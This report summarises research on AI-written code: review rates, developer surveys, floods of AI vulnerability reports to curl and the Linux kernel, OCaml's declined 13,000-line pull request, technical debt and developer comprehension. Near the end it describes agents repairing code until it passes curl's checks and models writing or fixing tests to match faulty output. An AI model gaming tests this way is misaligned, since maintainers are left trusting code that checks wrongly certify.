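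The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use than for others. Weighting each repository by its number of regular contributors removes this gap. In February 2026, for example, people reviewed 61.9% of the AI pull requests and 79.8% of the others. With the weighting, the rates were 74.6% and 76.3%, and in March the AI rate was slightly higher.

The first method counts every pull request equally, so a few repositories that merge many AI changes without review can lower the overall review rate. The weighted figures describe the projects where most contributors work, and those projects reviewed AI changes about as often as other changes. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The unweighted gap is useful for estimating how much AI-written code was merged without review, but it does not show that developers in general are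 more lenient with it.

Accounts that submit changes in bulk had the lowest review rates. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, and the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to under 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, the reviewed share fell less, to about 40%. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone, so some of the changes may not have involved AI.

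In early 2024, reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate was about 1.4 for AI changes and 1.8 for other changes. This rate falls whenever code grows faster than comments, even if reviewers are just as careful. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in 2024, and spreading the same number of comments over that much code would cut the rate to about 1.4. The decline therefore looks more like steady effort spread over more code than like reduced effort, although each line still gets less discussion.

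Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when a tool had left a trace, which happened in about 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. As in CodeRabbit's comparison, AI-written code without a trace was counted in the other group, which probably narrows the measured gap.

In other open-source data, human review of agent-written code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, however, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had given the agent the task. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer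 counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

### What developers report

Records of approvals and comments can't show how carefully anyone read the code, so some researchers have asked developers directly. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and, in July and August, surveyed 2,590 of their colleagues. The researchers asked developers who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code became common to compare how they review code now with how they reviewed it then.

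| Compared with before AI-written code | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who cannot explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

Of the respondents, 71% agreed that their reviews now focus more on high-level matters, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because automated tools caught the small mistakes. Reviewers may also focus on these matters because they have no time to read every line. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported bug but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the problem only after merging the fix.

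Of the respondents who answered, 78% said AI tools had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said the tools had made their reviews faster. But people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The most likely reason is that developers with the most to review turn to AI first. Even so, the result does not support the idea that automated review is enough to clear the backlog.

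These are opinions from one company, and only 9% of the developers contacted took part. Struggling developers may have been more willing to answer. But respondents said that authors left their comments unaddressed less often than before, and their answers showed no clear change in how often a team merged a change before they could review it.

A change can also reach a reviewer before its author has checked it. In Sonar's survey of technology professionals, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits when companies worry about this gap. The survey also doesn't measure how much code went unchecked. Someone who skips the check once a month can't answer "always", and a colleague may review the code later.

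Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors run an AI review on a change and deal with the results before asking a colleague to review it. Developers rated moving work back to authors and tools, and better support for reviewing from their employers, among the most helpful strategies. Running an AI review first would reduce reviewers' work somewhat, but the study did not measure whether teams that do this release fewer defects.

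## Open-source maintainers and the flood of AI contributions

Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes to it, and the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to judge whatever arrives. A company can tell its developers to check a change before they ask a colleague to read it, but maintainers have no such authority over strangers. A stranger can use a language model to produce a bug report or a pull request in minutes, and a maintainer may then spend hours working out whether it is any good.

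For reports of vulnerabilities, the cost depends heavily on how many are wrong:

hours per confirmed vulnerability = hours per report ÷ share of reports confirmed

If each report takes four hours to judge and 15% are right, the maintainers spend about 27 hours for each vulnerability they confirm. If only 5% are right, they spend 80 hours. The people who send the wrong reports do none of this work.

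### False reports at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has described the security reports the project receives in a series of blog posts, including *The pressure* (2026).

In 2019, curl began a bug bounty, which pays people who report real vulnerabilities. By the start of 2024 it had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The rest were usually easy to dismiss, but AI was making that harder. In December 2023, someone reported a memory error in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, then questioned the reporter, who replied with invented details. He closed the report that afternoon.

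In 2025, the share of curl's bug bounty reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* describes seven reports arriving within sixteen hours in January 2026. None of the first twenty reports that year identified a vulnerability, though some identified real bugs. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or a little more than $1,100 each.

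This flood of false reports was unusual. HackerOne, whose website handled curl's reports, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

### Better reports, and more of them

Within weeks, the reports to curl changed. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) reported that junk was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were again turning out to be vulnerabilities, although almost all reporters now used AI. The Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* adds that another 30% were ordinary bugs, and that curl was getting a report every day, up from one every 50 hours in 2025.

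One report every 50 hours is about 175 a year, and if 5% are valid, they contain about nine vulnerabilities. One report a day, with 15.5% valid, yields about 57. At four hours per report, judging them takes 1,460 hours a year instead of 700. The team also has six times as many vulnerabilities to handle, and for each one it must write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning to users. Judging each report probably takes longer too. In an October talk, Stenberg (2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*) estimated that it takes hours to days per issue, with better reports taking more time.

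Curl's bounty ended at about the same time as better tools arrived, so their effects can't be separated using curl's records. Stenberg mainly credits the tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, because many other projects saw the same change. When he asked on social media, maintainers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and Django, said they had seen it too. He called this an unscientific poll, and people who had seen the change were probably more likely to answer.

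Linux kernel developers report a similar shift. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted about one AI-hallucinated security report a week. *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) recounts that by March 2026 he was saying "we have real reports". Apart from curl's percentages, this evidence consists of maintainers' impressions, but Stenberg had complained about AI reports for two years and had little reason to overstate their quality.

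The reports are more accurate about code than about security, though more than half of those in curl's April figures still described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. In his October talk, Stenberg called many reports technically correct but wrong about security. They may correctly describe what the code does without showing that an attacker could gain from it. In one April week, curl confirmed one of seven reports, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* noted that several recent ones had resulted from unclear documentation. Willy Tarreau, who drafted new rules for reporting kernel security bugs, similarly explains in *Documentation* (2026) that most of the additional security reports should have been ordinary bug reports.

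Even a correct report can be useless if someone else has already sent it. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*).

curl has continued to receive many reports, with about ten a day during one week in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. curl had also asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, which on November 5 sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that Anthropic rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the others as low. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch, which should make them quicker to judge than most reports.

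### A flaw from 2001

All this work has made curl safer. One release in mid-2026 fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project at the time. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, one of them dated from March 2001 and could let an attacker bypass a login check in programs that use curl's library. People wrote that flaw, and 25 years of review and testing failed to catch it. The October release fixed 22 more. Stenberg says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project shipped this release a few weeks early because one flaw was rather significant.

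Some AI-assisted reports had been useful even before the change. In January, when curl was closing its bounty, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore its reports. He answers in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that a real vulnerability endangers users whoever or whatever found it. Attackers can run the same tools. Most of the flaws found so far are minor, though, and in May 2026 he noted that the last one rated high had been published in October 2023.

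The flood of reports may subside once the tools have found most of the old flaws. Something similar happened with fuzzing, which tests programs by feeding them many random or malformed inputs. But developers keep adding new flaws as they change the code, and Stenberg does not claim to know when the reports will level off.

### The 13,000 lines that OCaml declined

A pull request can create more work for a project than a bug report, because the maintainers must look after the code for as long as they keep it. In late 2025, Joel Reymont offered about 13,000 lines of code to the OCaml programming language. The code would let programmers use a standard debugger to pause a compiled OCaml program and inspect its variables.

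Reymont described the work on the project's forum, in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the code, while OpenAI's Codex reviewed it and wrote roughly the last tenth. Reymont wrote none of it, but directed the models for several days and checked what they did. He said that all the tests passed and that he could follow the code, though he would not have known how to write it.

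The maintainers declined the pull request. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists their reasons as copyright, a shortage of reviewers and a poor fit with how the project works. In passages Reymont quoted from the discussion, the project's side replied that it had known for years how to add such a feature, and that the difficulty was keeping the maintenance burden acceptable to the maintainers. They also conceded that OCaml had no clear policy on AI-assisted code.

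Another developer wrote on the forum that the change looked largely copied from OxCaml, a version of OCaml released by the trading firm Jane Street, and even lacked the same features that OxCaml lacks. People were already working on bringing the OxCaml code into OCaml. Reymont answered that he had asked an AI to compare the two and that it had found substantial differences, but an AI's comparison is weak evidence on a legal question.

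Nothing in this exchange shows that the code was defective. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would have needed 65 hours, more than eight working days, to read it once. Reymont offered to handle any problems himself, but a project cannot hold a volunteer to that for years. He concluded that projects want discussion and agreement before anyone writes the code, but he worked fastest by letting the AI write it first. He then set out to have AI build a new compiler for another language.

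### What reviewers ask for before they read

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the questionnaire study from October 2026, suggests that many reviewers share the OCaml maintainers' concerns. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries, recruited through public repositories and LinkedIn. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. This table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of those kinds.

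| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for reorganized code, where tests may miss an accidental change in behavior. The question about AI-written changes always came second and had slightly different wording, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

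Few respondents favored outright rejection. If a newcomer sent what looked like a one-off AI submission, 55.6% would first ask for signs that the newcomer understood it, and 12.6% would close it if it looked like unmodified AI output. A professional reply to the first review comments impressed 82.4% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile impressed 23.4%. These answers are stated intentions, and a maintainer with a long queue may be less patient.

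Records of what projects accept are harder to interpret. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% below the researchers' estimate of what it would otherwise have been. That rate covers all one-time contributors, whether or not they used AI, and it may be lower because submissions got worse or because maintainers became stricter. The closest direct measure is still METR's experiment, in which maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed their tests.

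### What each defense costs

Most projects with a policy on AI contributions accept them under conditions. According to a count cited in the survey paper, 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had such a policy. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted work, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Disclosure rules are easy to write but also easy to evade. curl added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. LWN reports that people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. In *Rejecting AI-generated code* on OCaml's forum, a maintainer complains about contributors who hide their use of AI. The survey suggests that one reason for hiding it is that reviewers are less willing to accept a change they know is AI-written. Disclosure rules therefore mostly burden honest contributors.

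Bans have a similar weakness, because a banned reporter can open a new account the next day. Stenberg also tried public ridicule, which helped somewhat but did not stop the reports. One person he ridiculed said it had ruined their professional life.

Curl kept receiving real reports after it ended the bounty, and they soon reached record levels without payment. But the drop in report volume lasted only about a month. In July 2026 the maintainers took a complete break from vulnerability reports and served only customers with paid support. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) sets out the terms of the break. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes great relief and no emergencies. The risk was that a serious flaw would stay unfixed for an extra month, and in early August he could not yet tell whether attackers had gained anything.

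Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Projects usually keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, but Tarreau argues that this achieves little when someone else can find the same flaw with the same tool the next day. The kernel's new documentation also treats AI-found bugs as public, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Public reports let people see what others have already found, which should reduce duplicates. They also reveal flaws to attackers before users have installed the fix.

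Automated screening takes maintainers little time, but it works only while weak submissions fail the checks. In January, Stenberg wrote that poor pull requests were not a problem for curl because nobody had to look at one until it had passed some 200 automated jobs. By October, AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had written. Agents can get through these checks by repairing their code until it passes. The curl project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

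Other projects limit newcomers more directly. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the LLVM compiler project, encourages newcomers to keep their first contributions under 150 new lines, not counting tests. Some projects refuse all outside contributions (ezyang, 2026, *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*). The immediate loss of code may be small, since an older study cited in the survey paper found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits.

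The larger harm is that fewer newcomers learn enough to become maintainers. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, an LLVM reviewer explains that reviewers now lump newcomers who do their own thinking together with those who submit AI output, and give both groups much worse reviews or none.

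## Technical debt and loss of understanding in growing codebases

When the OCaml maintainers declined 13,000 lines of AI-written code, one of their concerns was having to maintain it for years. Code that works when a team merges it can still make later work harder in two ways. It may be badly organized, which is technical debt, or the people responsible for it may not understand how it works, which can happen even when the code is clean.

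The bill-sharing app could have either problem without the other. If an agent writes the splitting function three times, the app has technical debt even if everyone on the team knows about all three copies. If the agent writes one tidy function instead, the app avoids that debt, but the team still might not know that the app represents refunds as negative amounts. A programmer who then adds a seemingly sensible check that rejects negative amounts will block every refund.

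### Knowledge that programmers hold

In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers hold the working theory of their program, meaning they know how its parts fit together, why they built it that way and what they can safely change. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies this idea to AI-written code and adds two terms. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Intent debt is the lack of a written record of the software's goals, its constraints and the reasons for the team's decisions. The team in the example has cognitive debt because nobody knows about the negative refunds, and intent debt because no document or test records the choice.

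Storey describes a student team in a course she taught on starting a business. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and the team had stopped making progress. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's account, and she allows that the code may have been messy too, so the case doesn't cleanly separate technical debt from loss of understanding.

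Programmers have always inherited code they didn't fully understand, but Storey is concerned that this gap in understanding can now grow faster, because developers can accept a model's code without forming the understanding that writing it by hand requires. She accepts that no single person needs to understand a whole system, provided the team together knows enough to change it safely. By that standard, the Claude Code team's statement that nobody has a complete mental model of the product is not by itself a sign of trouble. Better warning signs are changes with surprising results, reluctance to change the code, newcomers who can't learn the system, and dependence on one or two people who understand it.

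Technical debt could also fall while a team's understanding of its code declines. Storey expects AI tools to help reduce technical debt by reorganizing code and writing tests. But she also values human review because it spreads understanding across a team, and at the company that doubled its output, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how technical debt changed after projects began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. The study covered 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025, and used the file's date as the adoption date. It compared them with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and were similar in age, activity and recent growth.

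They then compared how the two groups changed. Suppose an adopting project goes from 100 warnings to 150, while similar projects go from 100 to 115 over the same months. The adopting project has 150 ÷ 115, or about 1.3, times as many warnings as expected, so the estimated effect is a 30% increase. This method removes trends that affect all projects, but it assumes that without adoption, the adopting projects would have changed like the similar ones.

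| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | No |
| Lines added per month | +29% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | No |
| Code complexity | +42% | Yes |

The gain in speed lasted about two months. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that He and colleagues found no significant gain. Warnings and complexity stayed high. The complexity score rises with the number of branches and loops, especially nested ones, and is meant to reflect how hard the code is to follow. The increase in complexity is 42% in the paper's main results but 25% in its discussion.

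Having more code explains much of the rise in warnings. In a second analysis, which controlled for each project's size and rate of growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. A project that grew as fast without Cursor would probably have collected about as many warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher, which suggests that the code was somewhat harder to follow.

Technical debt probably did not end the gain in speed. Projects with more warnings and complexity did add less code the following month, but He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel the boost from Cursor, far more than the rise they measured. They think it more likely that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. This explanation fits their finding that the gain in speed remained in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, although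 developers may also edit those settings mostly when they are busy.

A settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. Many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI. Both problems would tend to hide an effect, and as expected, warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the settings made at least 80% of the commits. But the typical project that adopted Cursor had only three contributors, and a company with dedicated testers might catch more of the debt. The data end in August 2025, so they don't cover current agents.

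### How long the problems stay

Technical debt matters less if developers soon fix it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits that carried a trace of one of five AI coding tools, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The study ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced, then checked whether they were still in the latest version of the project.

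About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of these problems, 89% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The most common was catching every kind of error at once, as in the `save_receipt` example. Another 6% were correctness problems, mostly uses of undefined names. In one project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never gave the constant a value, and a maintainer fixed the resulting error three weeks later.

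The researchers could trace 464,900 of the problems to the latest version, and 22.7% were still there.

| Time since the AI commit | Problems traced | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones should remain. The nearly flat pattern suggests that they remove most problems early and leave the rest. But the four groups come from different commits and probably from different versions of the tools, and checking only the latest code doesn't reveal when a problem disappeared. A problem also counts as gone if somebody deleted the code for an unrelated reason.

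The true share of problems still present may be higher. Two of the researchers checked 99 problems by hand. The accuracy figures they report imply that 9 of the 54 problems their method had classed as gone were still present, and 6 of the 45 it had classed as present were gone. If the full data had the same error rates, about a third of the problems would remain. However, the hand check also found that 14% of the flagged problems were not real.

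Liu and colleagues compared AI tools only with one another, so their figures can't show whether programmers leave AI-introduced problems in place longer than problems they introduced themselves. The AI commits they studied removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), which lends some support to Storey's hope that AI can tidy code. But the commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

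### Can another developer extend the code?

Warnings and complexity scores only predict that later changes will be difficult. A more direct test is to ask someone else to change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

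In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, different developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI assistance made the code harder to work with, developers who started from an AI-assisted solution should have taken longer or produced worse code than the others.

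Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in time or quality. They measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops when code contains known troublesome patterns. CodeScene, which developed the score, employs the lead researcher. The score may have been slightly better when the first developer habitually used AI, but this result was very uncertain. In the first phase, developers with an assistant finished about 31% faster at the median.

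The result may be compatible with the Cursor study, in which He and colleagues attributed most of the extra warnings to faster growth. In this experiment, everyone built the same feature, so a project had no chance to grow faster. One feature followed by one extension also leaves little time for debt to build up. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat, and they say their results predate the rise of coding agents. An agent that edits many files at once may produce a different kind of code.

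The experiment also could not detect a loss of understanding. Nobody in the second group had seen the code before, so they all knew equally little about it at the start, whether or not a model had helped to write it. The original developers are the most likely to lose understanding, and nobody asked them to return to their code.

### What developers learn while a model helps

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when they use AI for unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience. Each was given two short tasks using Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on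 request.

After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz about the library without using AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also call the gap 17%, but they report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

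The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assisted participants into six groups by how they used AI.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
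| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Participants who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without an assistant, while those who handed over the writing or debugging did much worse. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have learned more with any tool. The random assignment supports the overall gap in scores but not the differences between the rows.

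Other trials also suggest that how people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it, and the gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts. Shen and Tamkin both did their work through Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, so they had no obvious commercial reason to look for a harmful effect.

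### Finding faults in one's own program

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether developers understand the program they have just produced, which a quiz about a library doesn't show. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

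| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per fault found | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |

The AI assistant cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, and searching the resulting code took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed 20% of the faults in code they had written with AI, compared with 11.5% in code they had written by hand. They checked both kinds of code about the same amount, and ten admitted that they had looked over the AI-written code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

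Part of the gap comes from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the code written with AI. Memory helps people notice that someone has altered their code, but it helps much less with their own mistakes, which are already in the version they remember. The experiment may therefore overstate how well programmers find natural faults in their own handwritten code.

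The third column is closest to a reviewer's position, since a reviewer usually has not seen the change before. Developers who had worked with the assistant found more faults than people new to the code, so prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program builds some understanding. The methods were short, and participants looked for faults soon after the code was written. Several participants expected the difference to grow with larger programs.

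In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edits code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own programs, such as what a function was for and what would happen if a particular line changed.

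The agent users built more accurate games in less time but scored much lower on the questions. Beginners who used the agent produced games as good as those of more skilled students but understood them less well. A teacher or manager can therefore no longer assume that someone who submits a working program can explain it.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Agent users did slightly better because they started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting program, agent users did worse. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the first comparison because it no longer compares two randomly formed groups. But it suggests how a team could be productive for a while with little understanding of its code, as long as the code it starts from is good.

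Oertel and colleagues cite two smaller experiments that found less harm. In one, with 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved participants' performance on an existing codebase but not their understanding of it. The other, with 21 people, found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI. Neither experiment is large enough to rule out an effect like the one Oertel and colleagues found.

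### From one developer to a team

These experiments tested individuals for an hour or two on programs small enough to read in minutes. In large codebases, people fear that many such gaps add up across a team over months or years, but the evidence for that is mainly testimony. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) gathers practitioners' accounts of lost understanding. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, practitioners report harder maintenance and debugging, knowledge scattered among team members and lower productivity, and the loss can build up unnoticed. These accounts help describe the problem but can't show how common it is, because people who have had no trouble have little reason to write about it.

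Researchers could measure how well a team understands its software by asking it to predict which features a change would affect, then making the change to check the prediction. Comparing teams with different shares of AI-written code would show whether predictions get worse as the share rises. The projects would need to be similar in age and size, since people also forget code they wrote by hand.

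One objection is that a team doesn't need to understand code that an agent can explain or repair. In all these experiments, the researchers took away the AI tool, or left only a limited one, before testing people, but developers at work usually still have it. The loss of understanding then matters mainly when the agent fails or is unavailable, or when someone has to judge whether its repair is right. If agents become reliable enough, those cases will be rare, and a team might reasonably accept the risk for software that does little harm when it breaks.

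More capable agents help less when the missing knowledge was never in the code. An agent can discover that the bill-sharing app stores refunds as negative amounts, but unless somebody wrote down the reason, it can't tell whether the team chose this deliberately or whether another company's accounting software relies on it. Storey argues that agents need such records as much as people do, and that teams should write them when they make a decision because they may not be able to reconstruct the reasons later. She also warns that AI-written explanations can make a team feel that it understands its software when it does not.

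She also suggests having developers explain to colleagues code that they did not write, and having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way so that the team can relearn how it works. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that links users' needs, design decisions, code and tests into a guided path through a program. AI helps find outdated parts of the path, while people choose what to include and check that the links are right. The demonstration is a tour of the tool's own code, so it does not test whether such tours help a team change a large agent-written program.

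## Stronger automatic checks: mutation testing, property-based testing and formal specifications

A team that reads and understands less of its own code depends more on automatic checks, and most test suites could be much better. A version of the bill-sharing function that gets most bills wrong still passes the two original tests. Programmers developed better methods long ago but often skipped them because they take effort, and language models can now do some of that work.

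### Changing the code to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes. To create a mutant, a tool makes one small change to the program. It then runs the tests. If any test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. The tool then restores the code and tries another change.

score = detected mutants ÷ all non-equivalent mutants

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input. No test could detect it, so it doesn't count toward the score. This table shows what happens to seven mutants of the first version of `split` under the two original tests, which split 100 cents among four people and 90 cents among three.

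| Change | Result for 100 cents and 4 people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `cents // n` to `cents * n` | Four shares of 400 | Detected |
| `cents // n` to `cents % n` (the remainder) | Four shares of 0 | Detected |
| `cents` to `cents - 1` | Four shares of 24 | Detected |
| `* n` to `* (n + 1)` | Five shares of 25 | Detected |
| `cents // n` to `cents / n` | Four shares of 25.0 | Survives |
| `cents` to `cents + 1` | Four shares of 25 | Survives |
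| `[cents // n] * n` to `n * [cents // n]` | Four shares of 25 | Equivalent |

The tests detect four of the six non-equivalent mutants, a score of 67%. The mutant that uses ordinary division survives because Python treats 25.0 and 25 as equal. A test that detects it needs an amount that doesn't divide evenly, such as a dollar split three ways. A programmer who works out the right shares by hand will probably notice the missing cent.

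A model that takes its expected answers from the program's current output will not. It might add this test:

```python
assert split(101, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

The faulty function passes the new test, and both surviving mutants fail it, because one returns shares of about 33.67 and the other returns shares of 34. The mutation score is now 100%, but the test requires the function to lose two cents. A high score shows that the tests would detect a change to the code, which is useful only if the original code was right.

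Mutation testing also can't detect a missing check. If an agent leaves out an authorization check, the tool has no line to change, and the test suite can still get a perfect score.

The main drawback of mutation testing is the computer time it takes. A tool that changes a program in 2,000 places and runs a three-minute test suite each time needs 100 hours on one machine. Teams can reduce this by mutating only the lines in a new pull request and running only the tests that reach them. Somebody also has to review the mutants that pass the tests, because no tool can always tell whether a mutant behaves the same as the original program.

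Language models can write tests aimed at the mutants that existing tests miss. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes Meta's use of this approach. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) presents MUTGEN, a research tool that gives the model a list of the mutants its tests missed and prompts it for better tests. The resulting tests caught 89.5% of the mutants in one set of short Java exercises and 89.1% in another. They did better than tests from a model without this feedback and tests from EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests without a language model. They missed about 330 of 3,044 mutants, some of which may have been equivalent to the original code.

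Some of MUTGEN's tests failed at first on the unchanged program, and the tool repaired about half of them. Changing a test until it passes makes sense when the program is known to be right. With new AI-written code, the failing test may be right and the program wrong, in which case the repair would remove evidence of a defect.

### Checking a rule on generated inputs

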